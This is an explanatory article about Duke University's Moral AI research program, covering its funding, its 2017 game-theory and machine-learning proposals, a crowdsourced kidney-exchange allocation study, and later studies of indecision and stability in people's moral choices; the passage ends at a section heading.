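# Duke's Moral AI program: building human moral judgments into AI decisions

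## The program's origins, its funding and its 2017 proposal

Moral AI is an attempt by a research group founded at Duke University, in North Carolina, to build human moral judgments into the decisions of computer systems. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and the neuroscientist and data scientist Jana Schaich Borg have worked on it since 2015. They ask people to judge cases described to them, fit statistical models to the answers, and study how a computer could use those models to make decisions or advise the people who make them. Their main test case is deciding who should get a kidney.

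Philosophers have long argued about what can make an act right or wrong, so they supply candidates for what a model should include. Psychology and neuroscience contribute surveys and experiments to find out which of those candidates people actually care about. Computer science contributes learning algorithms, game theory and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's rankings into one decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg are still at Duke, he as professor of practical ethics and she at the Social Science Research Institute. Conitzer, who held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy there when the project began, has moved to Carnegie Mellon University.

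In this work, a moral judgment is a person's verdict on what is morally right or wrong in a described case. A morally relevant feature is a fact about the case that the person thinks should count in the verdict, such as a patient's age or whether a driver was at fault. People disagree about which features should count, and even those who agree may weigh them differently. Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to infer what they value and by how much. The program usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which it describes two patients by a few features each and asks which of them should get a kidney. One answer reveals little, but a researcher can use a few dozen, with the features changing from question to question, to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature.

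Kidney exchange is for patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney their body would reject. Suppose Ann's brother would give her a kidney but is incompatible with her, and Bob and his wife are in the same position. If the brother's kidney suits Bob and the wife's suits Ann, the two patients can swap donors. When there are many such pairs, an algorithm searches for a good combination of swaps. Waiting-list allocation is a separate task in which a kidney becomes available, usually from someone who has died, and a rule decides which listed patient gets it. A rule that works well for ranking patients for one kidney may not work well for choosing between sets of swaps.

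### Who has paid for the work

The first grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which was then distributing donations from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy for research on AI safety. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016), the institute recommended $200,000 for a project titled "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". The grant numbers are 2016-158697 and 2017-174867, although Duke University's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* dates the award to 2015. According to its summary, the project already aimed to build an AI system capable of plausible moral judgments in realistic scenarios, and to help people compare their own judgments with the system's output and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something.

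Duke's Bass Connections, which forms research teams of faculty and students, hosted the project from 2017. That year Sinnott-Armstrong received $225,000 from the John Templeton Foundation for "Towards a Culture of Questioning". The Duke team lists this grant among its outcomes, though the grant's title covers much more than AI. A separate charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, then paid $205,147 for work between July 25, 2018 and August 31, 2020 under grant TWCF0321, with Schaich Borg as director. The foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* shifts the emphasis to helping people. It states that algorithms "cannot replace human moral judgment" and that the team will study how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort such judgments and how best to present a correction. Conitzer also had public funding. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial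 Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges two National Science Foundation awards to him (IIS-1527434 and CCF-1337215) and two grants from the Army Research Office.

The largest grant, and the only one to attract much press, came from OpenAI. Its nonprofit parent reported paying Duke University $333,333 for "Research AI Morality" in its 2023 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, signed on November 13, 2024. The payment was part of a three-year, $1 million award. eWeek named Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator and Schaich Borg as co-investigator. Citing a Duke press release, it said the project aimed to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgments where morally relevant features conflict in medicine, law and business. According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he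 was not allowed to talk about the research.

Heise also wrote that the money paid for a professorship and that the three years would end in 2025. Duke University's entry for the award, *Making Moral AI*, instead classes it as a research grant and dates it from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026. The extra year may be an extension for spending money already promised, and the entry shows no second award. Sinnott-Armstrong also belongs to a newer Duke team with OpenAI money, but its project, Consilience, does not renew the moral AI grant. Duke University's *Deep Tech Duke Funds Four AI Metascience Projects Through OpenAI Partnership* describes Consilience as a project on AI support for interdisciplinary research, led by Brinnae Bent.

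The tax returns account for two thirds of the $1 million. OpenAI had paid Duke another $333,333 in 2022, labeled "Research Support", and listed no grant to Duke for 2024. It is unclear where the last third came from. Duke names OpenAI LP, the for-profit partnership, as the funder, and the returns cover only the nonprofit, so the partnership may have paid the rest directly. Or the payment may fall in a later year.

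Papers the group published in 2025 acknowledge OpenAI's support. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg discloses it along with funding from Templeton World Charity Foundation, Bass Connections and the Duke provost's office. OpenAI sells AI systems, so a reader might worry about it paying for research on whether AI can predict moral judgments. That concern can apply only to later work, because the 2017 paper and the 2020 kidney study predate the grant. Sinnott-Armstrong also has a commercial interest, as the owner of Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. In medical ethics, a patient preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. It is similar to the program's own models.

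### The complaint of 2017

Conitzer and his co-authors, who included the Duke researchers Yuan Deng and Max Kramer, set out the program's method at the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They say AI research has made progress across many fields at once because decision theory and game theory are general, so researchers can immediately use a better algorithm for planning under uncertainty in dozens of applications. Moral decisions have no such theory, they argue, so engineers have to write new rules for each setting, such as a self-driving car or a kidney exchange.

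The general aim of most AI systems is to bring about the best expected consequences. Conitzer and colleagues think this leaves out too much. Most people consider it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save five others, even though more people would live. Philosophers and psychologists explain this judgment by appealing to the difference between doing and allowing harm, to intentions, to rights and to roles such as the doctor's. A usable theory would have to express such factors in a form a computer can apply, presumably with numbers, and yield judgments about particular actions in a wide range of situations. The paper proposes two approaches, one based on game theory and the other on machine learning.

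### Game theory and the problem of betrayal

Game theory represents a situation as a tree of possible moves, with a payoff for each player at the end of every branch. The paper's example is the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Player 1 has $100. She may give any amount *x* of it to the experimenter, who triples it and passes it to player 2. He may then return any amount *y* of what he received. Player 1 ends with 100 − *x* + *y* dollars and player 2 with 3*x* − *y*. If she gives $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends with $125 and he ends with $75.

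If both players care only about their own money, player 2 returns nothing, because he loses a dollar for every dollar he returns. Player 1 foresees this and gives nothing. Player 1 ends with $100 and player 2 with $0, although they could have had $300 between them. In experiments, people in both roles generally do give money. Behavioral economists often explain departures from game theory by the limits of human calculation, but Conitzer and colleagues find this unconvincing here because the trust game is so simple. Their explanation is that many people think it wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 expects him to think so.

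Making the players altruistic, the obvious repair, does not account for how player 2 got the money. If player 2 values each dollar player 1 has at *a* times a dollar of his own, he maximizes (3*x* − *y*) + *a*(100 − *x* + *y*), and each dollar he returns changes the total by *a* − 1. He therefore returns nothing if *a* is below one and everything if it is above one, regardless of the size of player 1's gift, *x*. A subtler formula, such as one that includes a dislike of inequality, could make him return part of the money, but his decision would still depend only on the final amounts. If player 2 had $150 and player 1 had $50 by pure luck, the possible final amounts would be the same as after a gift of $50, so an altruist of this kind would have to act the same way in both cases. Yet keeping all the money seems worse when player 1 took a risk to provide it.

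The paper describes betrayal as a case where someone knowingly puts me in a position to benefit us both, or to benefit myself even more while significantly hurting them, and I choose to hurt them. Whether I owe the other player anything depends on what they could have had if they had not trusted me, which can only be found by analyzing the game. So the preferences cannot all be set at the start, and solving the game and deciding whom a player ought to care about have to happen together.

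In 2008, Letchford, Conitzer and Jain had proposed a solution concept (a rule for picking out how players will, or should, play) that does this. It first solves the game for selfish players, then repeatedly changes the players' preferences in light of the last solution and solves the game again. After each change, player 2 wants player 1 to get at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless that would leave player 2 with less than he would have had in that solution.

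The slides for *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, the paper by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, include a small example. A driver is waiting for a parking spot, and a second driver wants to get past. If the first driver stays put, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can either drive on, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish second driver would steal the spot, so she stays put. But if he wants her to get at least 3, as long as he gets at least 0 himself, he will drive on. She can then safely move aside, and both are better off than if she had stayed.

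The trust game shows why repetition matters. The paper draws a coarse version in which player 1 gives in steps of $50 and player 2 returns in steps of $100. Applying the 2008 rule to this version by hand gives the following.

| Round | Player 2 wants player 1 to end with | He returns, out of $150 | He returns, out of $300 | Player 1 gives | Final amounts (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
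| Selfish start | no minimum | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100, $0 |
| First change | at least $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $150, $50 |
| Second change | at least $150 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $200, $100 |

A third change alters nothing. Player 1 hands over everything, and the two of them share the full $300.

However, Letchford and his co-authors defined the concept only for two-player games of perfect information, in which everyone can see the whole state of play, as in chess but not in poker. The game tree also leaves out some moral distinctions. In one example, a runaway train is about to kill one person on the track, and Player 1 can leave it alone or switch it to another track, where it will kill a different person. The payoffs are 0, −100, 0 in one case and 0, 0, −100 in the other. The tree is formally symmetric because the words on its branches are not part of the game, yet many people think that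 switching the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not. Letchford and his co-authors propose a small extension that marks one action at each decision point as "passive". A solution concept could then treat harm through the passive action differently from harm through any other.

That repair works for the train, but many other features may need labels too, including desert. If a player deserves less because of earlier moves in the same game, a concept like the one from 2008 might capture that. But if he deserves less because he is a convicted criminal, the reason lies outside the game and somebody has to add it as a label. The slides include roles as another gap, with the example of choosing between saving one's own patient and saving someone else's. Each added label makes the method more faithful to moral thinking but less like the general theory that was the paper's goal.

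### Learning from people's judgments

In the machine-learning approach, a researcher first describes each dilemma as a list of values, called features. For a car about to crash, the features are the expected number of deaths under each action and who was at fault. For a kidney, they are the chance that the patient's body rejects it and how urgently the patient needs it. People then label the cases with their moral judgments. An algorithm learns from these examples to classify new cases as right or wrong, or to estimate how wrong an action is or the probability that it is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues want the classifier to be interpretable, because in ethics an agent should be able to do the right thing and explain why it is right. The slides use a toy decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few easy-to-follow yes-or-no questions.

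Choosing the features is difficult. The authors asked, for example, whether it matters that one potential kidney recipient has made a large donation to medical research and another has not. For a general system, they hoped to find abstract features that apply in every domain, and they pointed to existing lists such as Haidt and Joseph's "moral foundations" (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and the philosopher Bernard Gert's inventory of morally relevant features.

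The group had tried a version of this by September 2016. It used an existing set of short scenarios that people had rated from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring through her talk. Recommender algorithms, like those that suggest films based on a viewer's past ratings, predicted the ratings correctly 55 percent of the time. Kumar compares this with the 20 percent expected from random guessing, which is a weak comparison because always choosing the most common rating would normally do better than that. The result was preliminary, and the team was still trying to interpret the features that the algorithms had found.

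The two routes could support each other. The learning algorithm can use what a game-theoretic concept implies about a case as one more feature. And if people's judgments keep differing from what the concept implies, the pattern of differences shows which moral consideration the concept lacks.

Neither route determines whose judgments to use. The researchers did not think a moral AI system had to dictate one true answer where people disagree. A designer could adopt the values of one person or group, which they call a type of moral relativism, or keep only the values that everyone shares. Their more distinctive suggestion is to have models of people's values vote. Each participant answers enough questions for the researchers to build a model of that person's values. When a dilemma arises that none of the participants has seen, each model picks the option its person would probably choose, and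 the system counts the votes. A simple majority is enough to decide between two options. With three or more, majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the designer needs a voting rule from social choice theory. The researchers also expected aggregation to cancel out some individual mistakes, and much of the later argument about the program depends on that claim.

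The paper leaves open how a moral AI system should handle mistakes in human judgment. People judge the same dilemma differently when its wording or the order of the questions changes. According to the paper, a system has to reproduce these effects if the goal is to predict human judgments, but may have to avoid them if the goal is coherent judgments. A program meant to learn from people and also correct them has to do some of both. Conitzer raised a broader concern in a 2016 interview, saying that the same survey a hundred years earlier would have produced far more racist and sexist answers, and that a system trained on today's answers risks getting stuck at today's level of moral development.

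In the 2017 paper, the authors acknowledge that people most naturally describe a dilemma in ordinary words, but they rule this out because language processing was not yet good enough. The paper's game trees and feature lists are both substitutes for such a description. Current language models can read a full account of a case and return a judgment with reasons, so short feature lists now need a different justification. One is that a researcher can change a single feature, hold the rest fixed, and measure how much it matters to the person answering, which is much harder with a page of prose.

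### The route the program took

For a while the group followed both routes. In 2017 and 2018 one part of the Duke team surveyed people about kidney exchange, work it described as "bottom-up", while another had participants play the trust game and rate how wrong their own and their partner's actions were. The following year, in Duke University's *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, the team intended the kidney surveys to address pluralism, the fact that people respond differently to the same moral situation, and the trust game to help with situations that the developers had not anticipated. The team also studied when people would accept a computer's decision. In early surveys, acceptance had depended mostly on how capable people thought computers were, and less on concerns about fairness or harm.

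By the time of Duke University's *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*, the kidney surveys and the machine learning came first and the trust game last. The only paper on trust among that year's listed outputs is about predicting trust from the synchrony between people as they interact, not about an ethical solution concept. Machine learning on human judgments had become the program's main method. The 2017 paper had called for a general framework because solutions for single domains would not be enough in the long run, but the researchers then spent most of their effort on a single domain, kidney exchange. Kidney exchange is a good test case because algorithms already decide which patients receive which kidneys, and the features that might matter are few enough to list.

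## The kidney study: from survey answers to an allocation algorithm

The kidney study began as Rachel Freedman's undergraduate honors thesis at Duke, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017). She then developed it with Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account. The researchers asked people online to choose between imaginary patients, turned the choices into a score for each kind of patient, and gave the scores to an algorithm that arranges kidney swaps.

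### Finding the largest set of swaps

The algorithm starts with a pool of patient-donor pairs. Freedman and colleagues treat each pair as a point in a graph and draw an arrow from one pair to another when the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A swap is a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle. Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because all the operations have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which begin with a volunteer who has no patient of their own and gives to a stranger.

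Since nobody can donate twice, the chosen cycles cannot share a pair. Finding the best combination is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For each possible cycle or chain *c*, let *x*<sub>c</sub> be 1 if the exchange uses it and 0 if not, and let *w*<sub>c</sub> be the total weight of its transplants. The computer maximizes the sum of *w*<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub>, with each pair in at most one chosen cycle or chain. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the sum is the number of patients who get a kidney. The problem is NP-hard once cycles of three are allowed, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but specialized solvers can handle the pools in real exchanges.

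Often there is more than one best solution. Suppose pairs 1 and 3 each have a patient with blood type B and a donor with type A, while pair 2 has a patient with type A and a donor with type B. Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both. Either way, two patients get kidneys and one patient with type B goes without. A standard algorithm picks one of the two solutions based on details of the software that have nothing to do with the patients. Freedman and colleagues wanted people's moral judgments to settle this choice instead.

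### Which features should count

For the first survey, they recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. They asked each person for four features the policy morally ought to take into account and four it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded those the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility.

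Age came first, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against. Aspects of health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys came third (44 to 9). Having dependents came fourth (18 to 5), and the researchers kept only the top three.

Participants mentioned age most often partly because the instructions gave it as an example of a feature a policy might consider. The authors acknowledge this, and say they chose age because it often came up in informal trials and already plays some part in US kidney allocation. An open-ended question also measures what comes to mind more than what people would accept. Only nine participants said a criminal record should count, but the authors think perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked directly. Many people might also agree that dependents should count if someone suggested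 it.

### Choosing between patients

The second survey had 289 new participants. Each hypothetical patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These combinations make eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, every participant chose which patient should get a single available kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. Half of the participants saw each pair in the opposite order on the screen, to cancel out any tendency to pick the patient at the top. Participants took seven minutes on average to finish, so they spent an average of at most 15 seconds on each decision.

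| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
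| 70 | 5 a day | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most, and heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did. Age did not outweigh everything else, since a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above a 30-year-old with both drawbacks. Sinnott-Armstrong told a reporter, in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, that with enough participants such data could reveal whether people hold it against patients that their illness may be their own fault. This survey cannot quite show that, because a participant who turned down the drinker may have been assigning blame or may just have expected the new kidney to fail sooner.

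### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile *i* has a score *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the chance that a participant picks *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>).

Their small example has three patients and 100 answers for each pair. People choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. With these scores, the probability of choosing a over b is 1.00/(1.00 + 0.57), or about 64%, compared with the observed 63%. For a over c and b over c, the model gives 71% and 59%, compared with the observed 72% and 58%. It cannot match all three percentages exactly because only the ratios between scores matter, and three scores have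 only two independent ratios.

With the real data, the top profile has a score of 1.000 and the runner-up 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the top profile over the runner-up 1.000/1.236 of the time, or about 81%. The top profile's average predicted chance against all seven rivals is 94.0%, the same as its share in the survey.

These are the "direct" scores, with a separate number for each profile. Freedman and colleagues also print "attribute-based" scores, from a model in which each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. Some rows in that column appear to be transposed. According to the labels, cancer alone reduces the score to 0.132 and heavy drinking alone to 0.291, so a young patient with both should have about 0.038. The printed figure is 0.089, and 0.038 is given for the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. Every figure fits if the column is read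 in the order of the profiles' ID numbers. The same column is in the shorter version they presented at a conference in 2018. The slip does not affect the later results, because the simulations used the direct scores.

A profile's score reflects how often people chose it over others, not how strongly they preferred it. If everyone slightly preferred one profile to another, it would win every comparison between them and score far higher, just as it would if everyone's preference were strong. The top profile scored more than four times as high as the second, but the authors say this does not make saving one patient four times as important as saving the other.

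### Only as a tiebreaker

Freedman and colleagues limit the scores' influence by running the algorithm twice. In the first run, every transplant has a weight of 1, and the algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. In the second run, each transplant has the weight of its recipient's profile, but the solution must still include at least *Q* patients. The algorithm therefore uses the scores only to choose among solutions of maximum size, so they can never reduce the number of transplants.

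The authors illustrate the rule with a pool of four pairs in which the exchange can carry out either a three-way swap or a two-way swap. The algorithm chooses the three-way swap, even though someone might argue that one patient in the two-way swap matters more than the two patients who would miss out. They reason that every survey question compared one patient with one other, so the answers don't show how many patients of one kind are worth how many of another.

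Without the restriction, an algorithm that maximized the total score would give a kidney to one healthy 30-year-old who drinks little rather than give kidneys to seven other patients, one with each of the remaining profiles. The seven lower scores in the table add up to 0.483, less than half the score of the top profile. Few participants would probably have agreed to that choice, but nobody asked them about the number of transplants. The most important principle in the system, that more transplants are better, therefore came from the researchers and from existing practice.

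### What happened in the simulations

The researchers tested the method on a simulated exchange. They modeled its patients on those in the US national exchange where they had the data, and on the general US population where they did not. Each day some pairs joined the pool and some left, and the algorithm looked for swaps. Half of the matches fell through, as many do in practice when a late test shows a problem or a surgeon turns down the organ. Each experiment used 20 runs, each simulating five years.

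The standard algorithm and the one with priorities both matched about 62% of pairs. The priorities could have changed that rate, because the choice of patients today affects who is left to match later. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about the same rate, but the one with priorities matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A patient with type O can take a kidney only from a donor with type O, and a donor with type AB can give only to a patient with type AB. Pairs with either problem have few chances to swap, so a high score greatly improved their chance of a match and a low score greatly reduced it. Other pairs found matches at a similarly high rate under both algorithms. The policy would therefore hardly matter to a 70-year-old drinker in an easy-to-match pair, but it could determine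 whether one in a hard-to-match pair gets a transplant.

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order of the profiles. The results were almost unchanged, though in principle they could have differed. Suppose the algorithm must choose between saving one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient and saving two second-ranked patients. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.473), but the second pair does under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulated pool.

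The percentages in the table rank the eight profiles in the same order as the scores do. If only the order matters, the statistical model added little to this result, and the researchers could have used the percentages instead. A model becomes necessary when there are too many profiles for anyone to compare them all, as there would be in a real exchange.

### How far the results reach

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public, and they had no expert to tell them, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The study's hypothetical patients were all either 30 or 70, while real patients' ages vary. The researchers want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any real weights, although they doubt that medical training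 helps anyone judge how much a patient's small children should count. Dickerson, who had helped create the software for the US exchange, told The Outline that he did not think any of the team were "advocating for fully crowdsourcing the organ allocation process".

The survey also described a different situation from the one in which the researchers used its answers. Participants read about waiting lists and imagined giving one kidney to one of two patients, but the researchers applied their answers to a kidney exchange, where every patient brings a donor. Someone who would choose another patient over a heavy drinker for a deceased stranger's kidney might feel differently if the drinker's sister were giving up a kidney in the exchange. The study has no data on whether people's answers would change in this case.

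The researchers expect their main finding, that priorities mostly affect hard-to-match pairs, to hold with better surveys and real patient data. That seems reasonable, because the finding depends far more on the scarcity of compatible kidneys than on the participants' views on drinking.

### A hybrid of two methods

The paper also presents the study as an example of how to build morality into machines. In a top-down method, programmers give the computer a general ethical theory and let it work out what to do. But ethicists disagree about which theory is right, the theories are vague, and even a rule like "Minimize harm" could lead a computer to conclude that killing everyone would cause the least harm in the long run. In a bottom-up method, the computer learns from human judgments about particular cases. But it may pick up superficial patterns that fail in new situations and be unable to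 explain why an act is wrong.

Freedman and colleagues call their approach a hybrid. People first list the features that matter, which supplies a minimal theory. The weights of those features then come from people's choices in particular cases. Anyone who questions a decision can trace it to a patient's age, drinking or cancer. Freedman had called much the same procedure "bottom-up" in a thesis, so mainly the label seems to have changed. Freedman and colleagues think the approach works best in narrow fields where it is clear which features are relevant.

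Screening the features is also meant to keep out prejudices that people themselves reject. The authors report that most participants in the first survey did not find race acceptable as a criterion, so the profiles do not mention it and the algorithm cannot learn to use it directly. They concede that subtler bias could remain. If patients of one race more often have a second illness when they enter the exchange, perhaps because they had worse medical care, a penalty for other illnesses would lower their chances as a group. Participants may also picture a certain kind of person when they read about five drinks a day.

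### Allowing for disagreement

The scores combine everyone's answers into a single ranking, so a participant who consistently favored older patients has no visible effect on the outcome unless enough others agree. To address this, Freedman (2020) reanalyzed the same survey data in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*. She borrowed a model economists use to study demand for products such as cars, where buyers differ in how much they care about each feature. The model estimates the average weight people give to youth, light drinking and good health, and how those weights vary from person to person.

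Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, her algorithm draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own views. The algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants. Under the 2017 proposal, models of individual people would vote, and the majority could win every time, whereas random draws let a minority view prevail some of the time.

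Freedman measured success by the recipient's position in the ranking drawn, from 1 for the favorite profile to 8 for the least favored. Over 50 simulated runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the one using a single set of scores and 4.06 for the one treating all patients equally. All three matched about 62% of patients. Almost every patient with the top profile got a kidney under the single set of scores, while the new algorithm favored that profile less strongly.

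The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new algorithm is designed to satisfy the rankings it draws and the test measures how well it does so. The more interesting question is whether people would accept the element of chance, which the study did not examine. Two patients with the same profile could fare differently because the algorithm drew different rankings on the days their possible donors joined. Some people may find that fairer than a rule that always puts the same kinds of patients last.

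### What real exchanges do

No kidney exchange appears to have adopted weights from a survey of this kind. In the US national exchange, a committee sets them. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, by Woodbury and Stewart, describes the 2015 proposal, which a working group developed with the help of simulations and technical advisers from Carnegie Mellon and MIT. The proposal gives more points to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys and to pairs with difficult blood types, and keeps existing points for children, past donors and time spent waiting. UNOS, the nonprofit that has long run the national matching system, announced in *KPD system priority points updated* that the new points had taken effect. HRSA, the federal agency in charge of the system, lists more recent changes for 2025, which concern blood-type matching and the re-evaluation of donors.

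The US algorithm maximizes total points, so unlike the Duke algorithm, it can choose fewer transplants to include a higher-priority patient. Every match gets 100 base points, a rule still in the policy text from OPTN (2019), the national transplant network. A match for a patient who once donated an organ gets another 150. If nothing else differs, a two-way swap that includes one such patient scores 350 points and is chosen over a three-way swap that scores 300.

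The British rules are closer to the Duke design. Under *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy of the UK transplant service, NHSBT, the algorithm first maximizes the number of two-way exchanges, including those within three-way ones, and then the total number of transplants. After applying two more conditions of this sort, it uses a score to choose among the remaining solutions. The score depends mainly on how many earlier matching runs the patient has been through and how hard the patient is to match. The service's kidney advisory group drew up the policy, which does not take a patient's drinking into account.

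The closest official counterpart to the Duke surveys concerned the US waiting list. Larkin's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (2022) reports that 431 people compared features in pairs to help a committee design a new points system for kidneys from deceased donors. Medical urgency ranked highest. The participants were mostly professionals. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and only 1% came from the general public or other groups. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency has since told the transplant network to pause related work on the new system, after a review of cases in which organs went to patients out of turn.

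## Whether people's moral choices can be modeled: the later tests

In the 2020 kidney study, each participant answered every question once and had to make a choice each time. The team then turned the answers into scores. This method works only if people have settled preferences and a simple formula captures them. Over the next five years, the team and new colleagues tested both assumptions, mostly with the same sort of question about two patients and one kidney.

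### When people would rather not choose

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, let participants say that they would flip a coin. In a pilot with 15 comparisons, 62 people had this option and 60 did not. Those who had it chose it in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

Many people who wanted to flip a coin between the two patients apparently leaned toward one but did not want to act on it. Researchers often assume that such people see the patients as roughly equal and would pick at random if forced. If that were true, splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients should give the same result as forcing a choice, but the results differed. The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share was 77% with the flips split evenly and 89% with the flips left out. If the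 two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced.

In one of the paper's examples, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A survey that doesn't offer a coin flip can therefore make one drink a week look decisive. The 2020 survey didn't offer one, although its patients differed much more.

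To find out why people choose to flip a coin, McElfresh and colleagues wrote five possible reasons as formulas. Each formula scores patients by a weighted sum of age, drinking and number of dependents, and sets a threshold for flipping. A new group of 132 people answered 40 comparisons each. The researchers dropped 26 who never flipped, fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half.

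| Model | People it predicted best, of 106 |
|---|---|
| Flips when the patients are close in value | 29 |
| Flips when both patients have a high value | 22 |
| Flips when the patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Flips when both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Flips unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 |
| Neural network with no theory of indecision | 30 |
| Standard choice model | 5 |
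| Random answers | 1 |

Closeness, the usual explanation, did best of the five but ranked first for only about a quarter of the people. Twenty answers are few for telling such rules apart, and it is hard to see why anyone would flip a coin because one patient is a much better choice. The authors acknowledge that some of their modeling assumptions may be wrong. Still, the pilot alone is enough to reject the idea that a coin flip always means a tie.

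### Asking the same question again

A survey that asks each question once also cannot show whether people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran the first test of this on kidney cases. They invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The samples were small, with only 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second answering enough questions to be included.

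In the second study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested ones. In the paper's abstract, instability on contested cases is around 10% to 18%, but the paper's figures for individual cases range from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all the repeated cases.

Haste does not seem to explain this, since on one contested case people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They wavered most when the weights estimated for them scored the two patients nearly equal. This is a problem for the method, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. It also affects active learning, in which a computer picks each new question based on earlier answers. According to *On the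 Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), anyone using active learning in this field has to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. The true gap is probably larger than six points, because the comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which should be less noisy. More than half of the disagreement within a person could also come from fitting a model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed only 88% of the time.

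### A change of mind or just noise

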